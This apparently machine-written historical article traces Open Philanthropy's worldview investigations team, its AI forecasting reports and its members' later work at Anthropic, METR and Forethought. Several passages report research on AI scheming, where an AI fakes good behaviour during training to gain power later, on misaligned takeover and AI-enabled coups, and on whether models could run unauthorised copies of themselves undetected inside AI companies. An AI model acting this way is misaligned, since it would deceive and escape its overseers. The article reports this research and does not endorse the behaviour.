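# How Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team dispersed, 2023 to 2025

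## What the team was for and what it produced

Open Philanthropy is a San Francisco grantmaker that gives away money mainly for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. From 2019 it kept a small research team for what it called "worldview investigations". The team's job was to test the beliefs behind the organisation's spending, above all its beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Its members wrote several of the most discussed AI forecasts of the early 2020s, and the best known of them later moved on to grantmaking, to other research groups or to the AI company Anthropic. (Rethink Priorities, a separate research organisation, has a different team of the same name.)

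### Why a funder wanted its own researchers

Open Philanthropy funds causes that have little in common. In 2018 these included AI risk, pandemic preparedness, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and scientific research. Deciding how to divide money among them, which the organisation calls cause prioritization, depends partly on beliefs that no trial can settle. The case for spending on AI risk, for example, rested on a guess about a technology that did not yet exist, whereas researchers can measure how bednets affect malaria rates.

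Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation and was then its chief executive, had made that guess publicly. In 2016 he defined "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He argued that it had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, according to Open Philanthropy's October 2024 guide to its staff's writings on AI.

Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that Open Philanthropy had decided for the time being to hold more money in reserve while it looked for "more clarity and confidence" about its priorities. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he repeated an earlier statement that more than half of all available capital might well go to improving civilisation's long-term prospects, the category that includes AI risk. A mistaken belief about AI could therefore misdirect a large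 part of that capital, either toward AI risk or away from it.

As a remedy, the 2018 review announced a new function that would identify debatable views that played a key role in cause prioritization, examine the arguments for and against them, and publish the results so that outsiders could criticise them. The review's one example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial likelihood of arriving by 2036. Nick Beckstead led the work at first. Karnofsky hoped to have fairly thorough write-ups of one or two key beliefs by 2020, though not necessarily publishable ones. He said the organisation would count changing its own views as a major benefit of the work.

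Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined full-time at the start of 2019 and eventually led the team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls from an early meeting that the team wanted a thoughtful person who did not trust the staff or their advisers to be able to follow their views on AI, and then either be persuaded or tell them where they had gone wrong. The team modeled this on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes detailed estimates of what bednet distributions achieve per dollar. It knew that most of its audience would never read in that much detail, but it wanted them to be able to spot-check its work.

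### A slow start

In the review of 2019, its first year, Karnofsky called the work "significantly more challenging than expected", and added that he had expected it to be challenging. The questions spanned several fields and did not fit the methods of any one field. An analyst had to get up to speed on several large literatures with no hope of becoming an expert in any, collect comments from experts, and keep deciding which sub-questions deserved real effort.

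The team had started on several questions about AI risk. As its estimates of how long each would take grew, it dropped all but one: whether there was a strong case that transformative AI could well arrive within the next couple of decades. Three drafts on parts of that question were in late stages. The closest thing to a finished public example was still Luke Muehlhauser's report on which beings deserve moral concern, which predated the team. Karnofsky reported one new hire for the work, Tom Davidson, and called it "a very hard area to hire for". Open Philanthropy had more than 40 staff by then, so the shortage was of people who could do this particular job.

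The drafts came out over the following year or so. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed three public reports, by Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Davidson. He also set the team a second AI question: what risks transformative AI might pose, and what those risks meant for present priorities.

### AI soon

Carlsmith recalls a summary of the team's hypotheses from its early days: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." "AI soon" took the most work, and the three reports on it use different approaches to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.

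Carlsmith's own report supplied an input, an estimate of how much computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. Carlsmith (2020) says in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that the project grew out of arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of Anthropic. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he trusted most counts signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and he thought each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals across synapses per second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he thought would plausibly cover learning as well.

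His other methods served mostly as checks. One scales up from a piece of the nervous system that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and gave estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second, depending on the model of the retina. Another uses the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation to set an upper limit, and the last is based on how much information the brain's parts pass to one another. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance that the task needed more than 10²¹. A graphics chip costing about $10,000 could already do up to 10¹⁴. He added that knowing how to train such a system is a much bigger challenge than having the hardware to run it.

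In her report, usually known as "Bio Anchors", Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when a company or government could afford that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. Nobody knew the training requirement, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. Some start from the computing power of the human brain and vary the length of the tasks the model must learn to complete. Another adds up the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. She divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

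*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's best guesses as an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. She later gave the first figure as roughly 15%. The range matters more than the midpoint here, since her median was 2090 under conservative settings and 2040 under aggressive ones. When she released her draft in September 2020, she asked readers in *Draft report on AI timelines* not to share the draft's key graphics, because the numbers were still changing and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

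Davidson's first report, Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, almost entirely ignored the technology itself. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew little more than how long people had been trying to build AGI. His method treats AI research since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and uses the record of other ambitious technologies to set the starting odds of success. A trial can be a year of calendar time, or a given increase in research effort or computing power. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors*, and about 20% by 2100.

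He chose 2036 so that readers could compare the result with Karnofsky's figure. One report's estimate was above that figure and the other's was below it, so the belief that had prompted the work still looked reasonable. Their estimates for the whole century differed by a factor of four, which shows how much the answer depended on the method.

Later events have tested Cotra's forecast the most. Most of its error came from one number, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was closer to 200%. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed progress would be slower for transformative AI. Halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of roughly 68% a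 year, so her estimate would have been too low even without that adjustment. She warned in her report that she had spent less time on this part than on any other main component.

The rest of the model held up fairly well. Her estimates of how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper were close. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's later version of the model, the result was 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had objected that some new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such shift has happened, but that he was right to expect AI before 2050. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two loosely estimated inputs, a criticism that looks stronger now than it did then.

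All of these dates are now outdated. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that software forecasts she had made in January 2026 already felt "much too conservative". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that one member had moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that a second had moved his by a similar amount.

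### AI fast, AI big, AI bad

"Fast" refers to takeoff, the transition from AI that is merely useful to AI that can do everything. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson measured it as the time between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate 100%. He extended Cotra's model with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and put about even odds on takeoff lasting less than three years. The loop also moved the model's median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. A short takeoff would leave governments and companies little time to react.

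For "big", he turned to economics. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether annual growth could exceed 30% by 2100, which would mean a doubling every two or three years. He argued that growth sped up for most of the past 10,000 years because extra output supported more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI that can substitute for workers would restore it, he argued, because an economy can turn output into more machines much faster than into more people.

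In Open Philanthropy's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson gave AI at least a 10% chance of driving explosive growth this century. He also saw at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years. This report probably came closest to the founding aim of inviting criticism, because it links to reviews by economists, some of them sceptical, and to Davidson's exchanges with them.

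The case for spending money on safety rested on the last hypothesis. Carlsmith's *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, circulated as a draft in 2021, starts from the idea that "creating agents much more intelligent than us is playing with fire." Carlsmith argues that companies will have strong reasons to build systems that plan and act in the world. Such systems may be much harder to build with the right aims than with subtly wrong ones, and a system with almost any aim can pursue it better with more power. He split the argument into steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities. He estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

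Cotra was more pessimistic about one scenario. In 2022 she argued that takeover by misaligned AI was more likely than not if companies raced to train the most powerful systems they could by the most straightforward method. Her conclusion depends on that condition, so the two figures do not contradict each other. In 2023 Carlsmith published a long report on "scheming", in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training to gain power later. He called scheming a "disturbingly plausible outcome".

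### Who belonged to the team

The team had a small core. Beckstead led it at first, and Carlsmith led it later. Cotra and Davidson wrote most of the other well-known reports, and Lukas Finnveden worked on subjects such as making deals with misaligned AIs. David Roodman did not officially work with the team, but his report on the long-run path of economic growth often appears beside theirs, and Davidson built on it. The organisation also used the label "worldview investigations" for work from outside the team. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger listed under it a framework for valuing health and income gains by Berger and Peter Favaloro, who worked on the organisation's global health side.

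Karnofsky sponsored the team and popularised its work. He wrote or co-wrote the annual reviews that set its tasks, and he kept charge of the grants aimed at the long-term future after Berger became co-chief executive in June 2021. That year he started a blog, Cold Takes, where his "Most Important Century" series combined much of the team's research into an argument that this century could be the most important in human history, because advanced AI could speed up science and technology enough to bring about a deeply unfamiliar future. He called Cotra's method the best available for estimating when such AI would arrive, but conceded in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that it had nothing like the decades of expert work behind climate models. The series reached many people who would not usually read a 200-page report, and Ezra Klein interviewed him about it for *The New York Times*.

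Even so, the conclusions were the writers' own. When Open Philanthropy introduced its collection of these writings in 2024, it said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagreed.

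## Holden Karnofsky: from co-chief executive to AI safety standards, Carnegie and Anthropic

Karnofsky, who sponsored the worldview investigations team and popularised its research in the "Most Important Century" series, left Open Philanthropy in stages. On 20 January 2023 he told staff that he would take leave to try working directly on AI safety. He announced this publicly on 23 February and began his leave on 8 March, expecting to be away for about three months, perhaps longer. In July he took a narrower job at Open Philanthropy. He moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

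As Karnofsky moved between employers, he kept trying to get AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and to have protections ready before those abilities arrived. In 2026 he led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy on this, which removed its implied promise to pause if the protections were late. People who had relied on that promise objected strongly.

### Stepping down in 2023

Karnofsky gave two reasons for his leave. He was very concerned that transformative AI could arrive soon, possibly within the decade. He did not put the chance above 50%, but found it too high for comfort. He also thought he might help more by working on safety directly than by making grants.

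He also preferred building organisations to running one indefinitely. He had already handed over GiveWell, which he co-founded, and since 2018 he had been discussing with Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz how Open Philanthropy could run without him. They had spent more than a year preparing for this step, so the plan predated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The excitement that followed the release may still have affected the timing.

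Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the organisation's grantees and critics write, worried that Karnofsky was leaving a position with a lot of leverage over AI safety. Moskovitz agreed about the leverage, but replied that Karnofsky could apply his knowledge more directly to the problem, and that "we're in shockingly short supply of that kind of person".

Another reader asked whether Berger, who seemed to favour global health, would cut spending on causes aimed at the long-term future. Moskovitz said this oversimplified Berger's views and that the four of them had always made such decisions together. He thought Open Philanthropy was spending too little on existential risk, even without giving extra weight to future generations, and expected that spending to rise. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had disappeared, he now expected advanced AI sooner, and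 Open Philanthropy had spent less than its theoretical budget the year before.

When his leave ended, Karnofsky stayed at Open Philanthropy, although he had said that he would join or start another organisation if he went full-time on AI safety. Karnofsky (2023), in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, announced on 27 July that he would work only on AI, as Director of AI Strategy. He explained in a footnote that he did not yet want to move and that Open Philanthropy was the best place for this work "at least for the time being", and he stayed for nine more months.

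### The case for safety standards

Karnofsky first used his leave to explore AI safety standards, which are documented expectations that AI companies will not build or release systems that tests show to be too risky. Companies would adopt them voluntarily at first, and governments might enforce them later. He wanted to help the Alignment Research Center write standards strict enough to protect people and practical enough for the major companies to sign. The nonprofit's evaluations team later became METR, a separate organisation. According to his METR profile page, *Holden Karnofsky*, he was an unpaid adviser.

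He explained the appeal that summer on the podcast 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy. In Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he argues that people who disagree about which AI risk matters most can still agree to measure the risks before releasing a system. He usually prefers to deal with problems as they appear, and sympathizes with people who distrust long-range planning. He made an exception for AI because the team's "AI fast" hypothesis implied that it would be too late to design tests and rules once the danger became obvious.

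This argument does not depend on AI being smarter than people. Companies can copy software, so systems that matched the most capable humans could soon outnumber them and then work on making themselves cheaper to run. Karnofsky thought this alone could be enough for humans to lose control.

Standards were one of four things he recommended in the interview. The others were research on giving AI the right aims, better information security, and a successful AI company that was also careful. Such a company could influence regulation and pay for safety research on the most powerful models. He reminded listeners that he was married to the president of Anthropic. He also warned that a company like this could do a lot of harm by speeding up the race, and said he did not want people to think he was recommending that they start one.

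Although Karnofsky worked on voluntary policies, he wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were all up to him, the world would pause AI development. But he was unsure about partial pauses. For example, a temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and buy more chips, so progress after the ban could be much faster than it would otherwise have been. Rules with too many loopholes could drive the most cautious people out of AI development and leave it to the least cautious. A promise to pause only if tests found a specific danger seemed easier to agree on, because people who doubted the danger could accept it too.

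### Carnegie and the conflict of interest

On 29 April 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie. He said he left because people were still confused about how much influence he had over grants, even though he no longer did much grantmaking, and because he wanted to get away from the power that comes with being a funder. He added that the confusion was an especially serious problem because he was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

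Karnofsky already had a conflict of interest while he ran Open Philanthropy's giving on AI risk, which he did until his leave in 2023. His wife, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI in late 2020 to help found Anthropic, and he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. METR disclosed that he had a financial interest in both companies through her. When he moved to Carnegie, he left Open Philanthropy's staff but stayed on its board, at least initially.

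Open Philanthropy credited Karnofsky with doing more than anyone else to establish its culture and institutional views, and with persuading it to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks. During his time there, its annual grants grew from single-digit millions of dollars to many hundreds of millions.

Carnegie appealed to Karnofsky partly because its network was well outside his own. He hoped to interest people who knew international affairs but were not part of the existing AI safety community. He planned to study which AI capabilities could make a global catastrophe more likely, how to spot early warning signs of them, and what protections they would require. He described this as a continuation of the previous year's work.

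He developed the idea at Carnegie in papers on "if-then commitments" and "tripwire capabilities", the abilities that would trigger a commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* gives a general form: if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay releasing or developing the model if it needs more time to prepare them. A reader quotes this form in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

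Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in September 2023, is the best-known policy of this kind and provides a real example of an if-then commitment. If a model might help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to applying a set of protections it calls ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. Some of them guard against "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic does this with classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous material. Other protections make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run their own copy.

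Anthropic turned these protections on in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the danger was low, though its tests had not shown that the danger was high.

The Carnegie paper also addresses the objection that if careful companies pause, careless ones will end up with the most powerful AI. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its commitment if a rival that had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. This clause became important later in arguments about what Anthropic had promised.

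### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the hire the following month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, and a company spokesperson confirmed it. His title was "member of technical staff", and he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on other safety planning for highly advanced AI. The hire put a third close family member in an influential role, alongside Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, Karnofsky's former roommate.

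He had started on the policy earlier. Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began spending a lot of time advising Anthropic on it about a year after the company adopted it, which would be around autumn 2024, when he was still at Carnegie.

In July 2025 he told Wiblin that a leading AI company could help with safety by developing cheap protections that competitors might copy, trying out policies that regulators might later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. He thought humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but still gave roughly even odds of things going well.

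Karnofsky believes that the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak on weapons questions, but he is unsure whether the ASL-3 protections were worth all the effort. Many teams with other priorities had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same checks. A public goal with the leadership's backing made this work easier to coordinate.

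Karnofsky is more doubtful about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to focus on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that this drew attention away from many duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks, and he accepts some of the blame because he had emphasised model weights himself. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by Anthropic's own skilled employees.

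### Version 3

In February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky began pushing for a major revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The revised policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, also names him as the person who led its development.

The earlier versions used one list of thresholds and protections to describe what would make AI safe worldwide, to assess Anthropic's risks, and to set the company's targets. Version 3 separates these purposes. The worldwide requirements are now recommendations for the whole industry. Risk Reports assess the dangers of all of Anthropic's models, including those it only uses internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals the company believes it can reach. The biggest change is that Anthropic no longer implies it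 will pause on its own whenever its protections fall short.

Karnofsky argues that the old requirements were about to become impossible to meet. The next levels would have required Anthropic to protect model weights from state-backed attackers, and its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

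He also thought the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. If the company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to stop work, so it faced enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. He expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write when their conclusions have less drastic consequences.

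This is a good reason to loosen the link between assessments and pauses, and also to let outsiders check the assessments. Version 3 was cautious about outside checks, requiring external review only for models with extreme capabilities. Karnofsky explains that impartial reviewers are hard to find, partly because many of Anthropic's staff have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. The company wanted to start reviews earlier but did not commit to doing so. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 in April 2026 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

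### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

Much of the criticism was about trust. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another said the revision broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on when making career decisions.

Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he always saw the first policy as a draft, and he would never have agreed that only its details could change. He was also surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of those promises.

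Karnofsky's record is fairly consistent. The commenter who complained about Anthropic's employees excluded him from the complaint. Another reader disagreed and pointed to the Carnegie paper, whose general formula includes a delay and has no exception for competitors, although the escape clause appears later in the paper. Karnofsky replied that his writing on if-then commitments had always aimed at regulation and had generally discussed such clauses.

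But the escape clause does not settle the matter in Anthropic's favour. Under METR's original proposal, a company would have to exhaust the alternatives before using such a clause, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached that point.

Karnofsky considered waiting and using the clause when the time came. He decided against it because he expected the announcement to cause little alarm and to teach other companies that they could drop commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. He also thought that working from two incompatible plans in the meantime would confuse staff.

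In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic was right to admit the situation but still had to face consequences for going back on its word. He quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. One reader asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

Other critics focused on politics and money. Karnofsky had written that there was too little political will for regulation that could keep AI risk low, and agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked why such an important sentence was buried two-thirds of the way through a long post. Another argued that Anthropic's leaders could help create the political will by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Another commenter was astonished that so few people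 had mentioned how much money Dario Amodei and, through his wife, Karnofsky stood to gain when Anthropic went public.

Karnofsky had written that regulation had not come close to requiring ambitious protections or pauses. A commenter also objected that binding rules already existed, citing the European Union's Code of Practice for AI companies, under which a developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer judges this by its own safety framework, so a company that loosens its framework may also loosen what the code requires of it. This makes the wording of such frameworks matter more than Karnofsky's account suggests.

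### When he would pause

Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could be right in various circumstances that might plausibly arise, which he describes in a private document. He has very low confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. Whether to pause would depend on the political environment, what evidence of danger Anthropic could show, and who would find it convincing.

Much of his reasoning comes from the ASL-3 case. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had once imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to convince governments. He now expects a long "grey zone" in which a company cannot show whether its models are safe or dangerous.

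Karnofsky thinks a company that paused at the start of the grey zone would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that some of its competitors would see an opportunity to raise money and recruit staff. He also believes a company in the lead is more credible when it calls for everyone to slow down. He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

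In the same post he predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Nine months later Anthropic did slow down somewhat, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Dario Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is still far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought the old requirements might take, and Anthropic delayed voluntarily, without any incident forcing it to.

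## Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden: grantmaking, Forethought and Redwood Research

Cotra, Davidson and Finnveden all left Open Philanthropy's research team. Cotra began making grants in October 2022, a few months before Karnofsky went on leave. She ran the organisation's technical AI safety funding, then advised its leadership, and left in December 2025 for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Davidson was publishing with a new research group, Forethought, by March 2025. Finnveden moved to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, that summer. Cotra has explained her reasons at length, but Davidson and Finnveden have said little publicly about theirs.

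### Cotra's first grants

Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in July 2016, straight out of university, and led no grants in her first six years there. Part of the reason was how the organisation chose projects in technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave safely. She told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that most of these decisions had depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She thought that was reasonable, but she also wanted an argument for each line of research: which problem it addressed, why it might work, and how success would help prevent an AI takeover.

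A month after Cotra started making grants, FTX collapsed, and so did its charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund. The fund had promised money to hundreds of people. Some would never receive it, and others feared they would have to pay it back. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency grants, and she made about 50 in roughly six weeks.

The technical AI safety programme also needed a leader. Beckstead, the first leader of the worldview investigations, had later managed this programme too, until he and his colleagues Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson left in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Asya Bergal the smaller ones. Beckstead went on to run the FTX Future Fund, whose collapse helped draw Cotra into his old job.

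Accounts differ on when Cotra took charge. In *New roles on my team*, a post from October 2023, she wrote that she had been running the programme since about late January that year. In the interview two years later she said she took over in late 2023, and her METR staff biography, *Ajeya Cotra*, gives 2024. Her post is the best evidence, because she wrote it within a year of taking over and was already describing herself as the programme's leader. METR's date is compatible with it, since she still held the job for most of 2024.

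### One person and $25 million

Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022, and that she had recommended a similar amount by October 2023. Both amounts were considerably higher than those of the previous several years, when more people had worked on these grants.

Until that month, Cotra was the only person working mainly on technical AI safety. Max Nadeau, her first programme associate, had joined the week before. The biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each, and the team that helped bring people into these fields had eight.

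The programme was short of time more than money. Cotra had not managed to open a public application form or get to know academics who might work on safety, and she thought the programme could easily double its giving with more staff. She had closed most of the old programmes and was starting almost afresh. Many basic questions were still unanswered, such as how to tell whether a technique for interpreting a model's inner workings is any good. She was recruiting when she wrote this, so she had a reason to emphasise how stretched she was, but the headcounts support her account.

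An independent alignment researcher replied to the post that they felt "helplessness" at the idea of applying. They believed that training an AI on varied tasks would make it broadly capable without giving it reliably good values. They argued that everything an AI learns about the world pushes it towards the same facts, whereas many different goals could produce equally good behaviour in training. The researcher expected neither Cotra nor her leadership to share this view, and so doubted that joining the team would change what it funded, which was a fair worry given how few people made the programme's decisions.

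### A harder test for AI agents

Cotra wanted to base grants on her own understanding of the research, but she also had renewals to decide. For renewals and people who approached her, she relied mostly on track records and whether applicants seemed committed to reducing the risk of AI takeover. She also built one programme around a detailed argument of her own.

From late 2023 to mid-2024, that programme funded benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Cotra wanted early warning if agents were about to become very capable. Her call for proposals described what makes a good benchmark, gave good and bad examples, and urged applicants to make their tasks much harder. The call led to $25 million in grants. A companion call for other evidence about AI's effects, such as surveys and randomised trials, led to another $2–3 million.

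Cotra described to 80,000 Hours the case against working this way. Forming a view of a research field takes months, during which the money goes unspent, and the funder will probably still want to spread its grants across different approaches because reasonable people disagree. With less effort per grant, she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas. She answered these objections by saying that studying a field closely changes the details of decisions and lets a funder help researchers find the most useful version of an idea.

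Her advice about harder tasks looks good in hindsight. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", meaning how long a human expert would need for tasks that the AI completes about half the time. In early 2026 Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The plausible range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR's test had too few sufficiently hard tasks left.

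### From grantmaking to METR

Karnofsky had been Cotra's manager, and until he left they used to argue at length about the substance of her work. She wrote a long memo on how Open Philanthropy should fund AI safety and hoped the remaining leaders would debate it with her, but they had less time than he did and knew less about AI. They were somewhat sceptical of her approach but let her try it.

Cotra felt alone with the project. Her idea was still vague, so it was hard to hire people for it. She also says she was a perfectionist manager and might have finished the benchmark grants faster by herself.

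Karnofsky had also wanted her research more than anyone else. She thinks that under different leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside group to do it. She says the leadership's demand for such work "evaporated a little bit" after he left.

In September 2024 Cotra took four months off. She planned to write independently afterwards, but Open Philanthropy was choosing a new director for its work on global catastrophic risks, and she thought a newcomer could use help from someone without a programme to run. The job went to Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president. Cotra spent most of 2025 helping Oehlsen work out what past grants had achieved and how expectations about AI should shape the strategy. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy described Cotra as working on forecasting again, and Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra* gives her last title as senior advisor.

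Cotra enjoyed working with Oehlsen and found she worked more, with less strain. But she still wanted to study one subject in depth, and talked to Redwood Research and METR about jobs. She thought that if she were starting her career again, she would probably apply to an AI safety research group instead of Open Philanthropy.

She also missed the openness that had first attracted her. Open Philanthropy had once hoped to publish its reasons for turning down grants, and it had written publicly about the strengths and weaknesses of its first two programme officers. It gave up both. As arguments over AI policy became more hostile from 2023, it grew even more careful, because many projects would struggle if it got into trouble. Cotra understood the caution but wished Open Philanthropy would explain and defend itself more. She said these things bothered her much more when her daily work was going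 badly.

She was harsher on herself in *I'm never satisfied*, an essay from mid-2026. The first goodbye message she thought of, which she did not send, said that she had "failed to figure out how to add value here" for years. Her manager expected her departure to worry many people on the AI team, which then had about 45 members, and asked her to reassure them that she believed in their work.

At METR, Cotra found the close team with a shared project that she had lacked. She and Hjalmar Wijk led a study of whether AI models could run copies of themselves inside AI companies without permission or detection, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic cooperated. For the study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was a malicious version of its model Claude and looking for ways to run such copies. METR could now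 investigate the Open Philanthropy team's "AI bad" hypothesis inside the companies. Behind that hypothesis was the worry that an AI might seek power and hide that it was doing so.

### Davidson and Forethought

Davidson published his takeoff report at Open Philanthropy in 2023 and was publishing at Forethought by 1 March 2025. He also worked as a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government created in 2023, so he must have worked there between then and early 2025. Neither Davidson's website nor Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page gives exact dates or a reason for his move.

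Forethought is a small nonprofit that studies how the world should handle a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI. Davidson founded it with Max Dalton, William MacAskill and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Dalton, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, was its first director. MacAskill is a philosopher who helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Forethought's work has much in common with the worldview investigations, but its researchers work for a separate organisation instead of a funder.

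Davidson's research there has focused on how a few people might use AI to seize power and how quickly AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published on 15 April 2025. Davidson and Finnveden had largely conceived it at Open Philanthropy. The report starts from the fact that a would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's jobs, which would remove an important protection against coups, even in established democracies.

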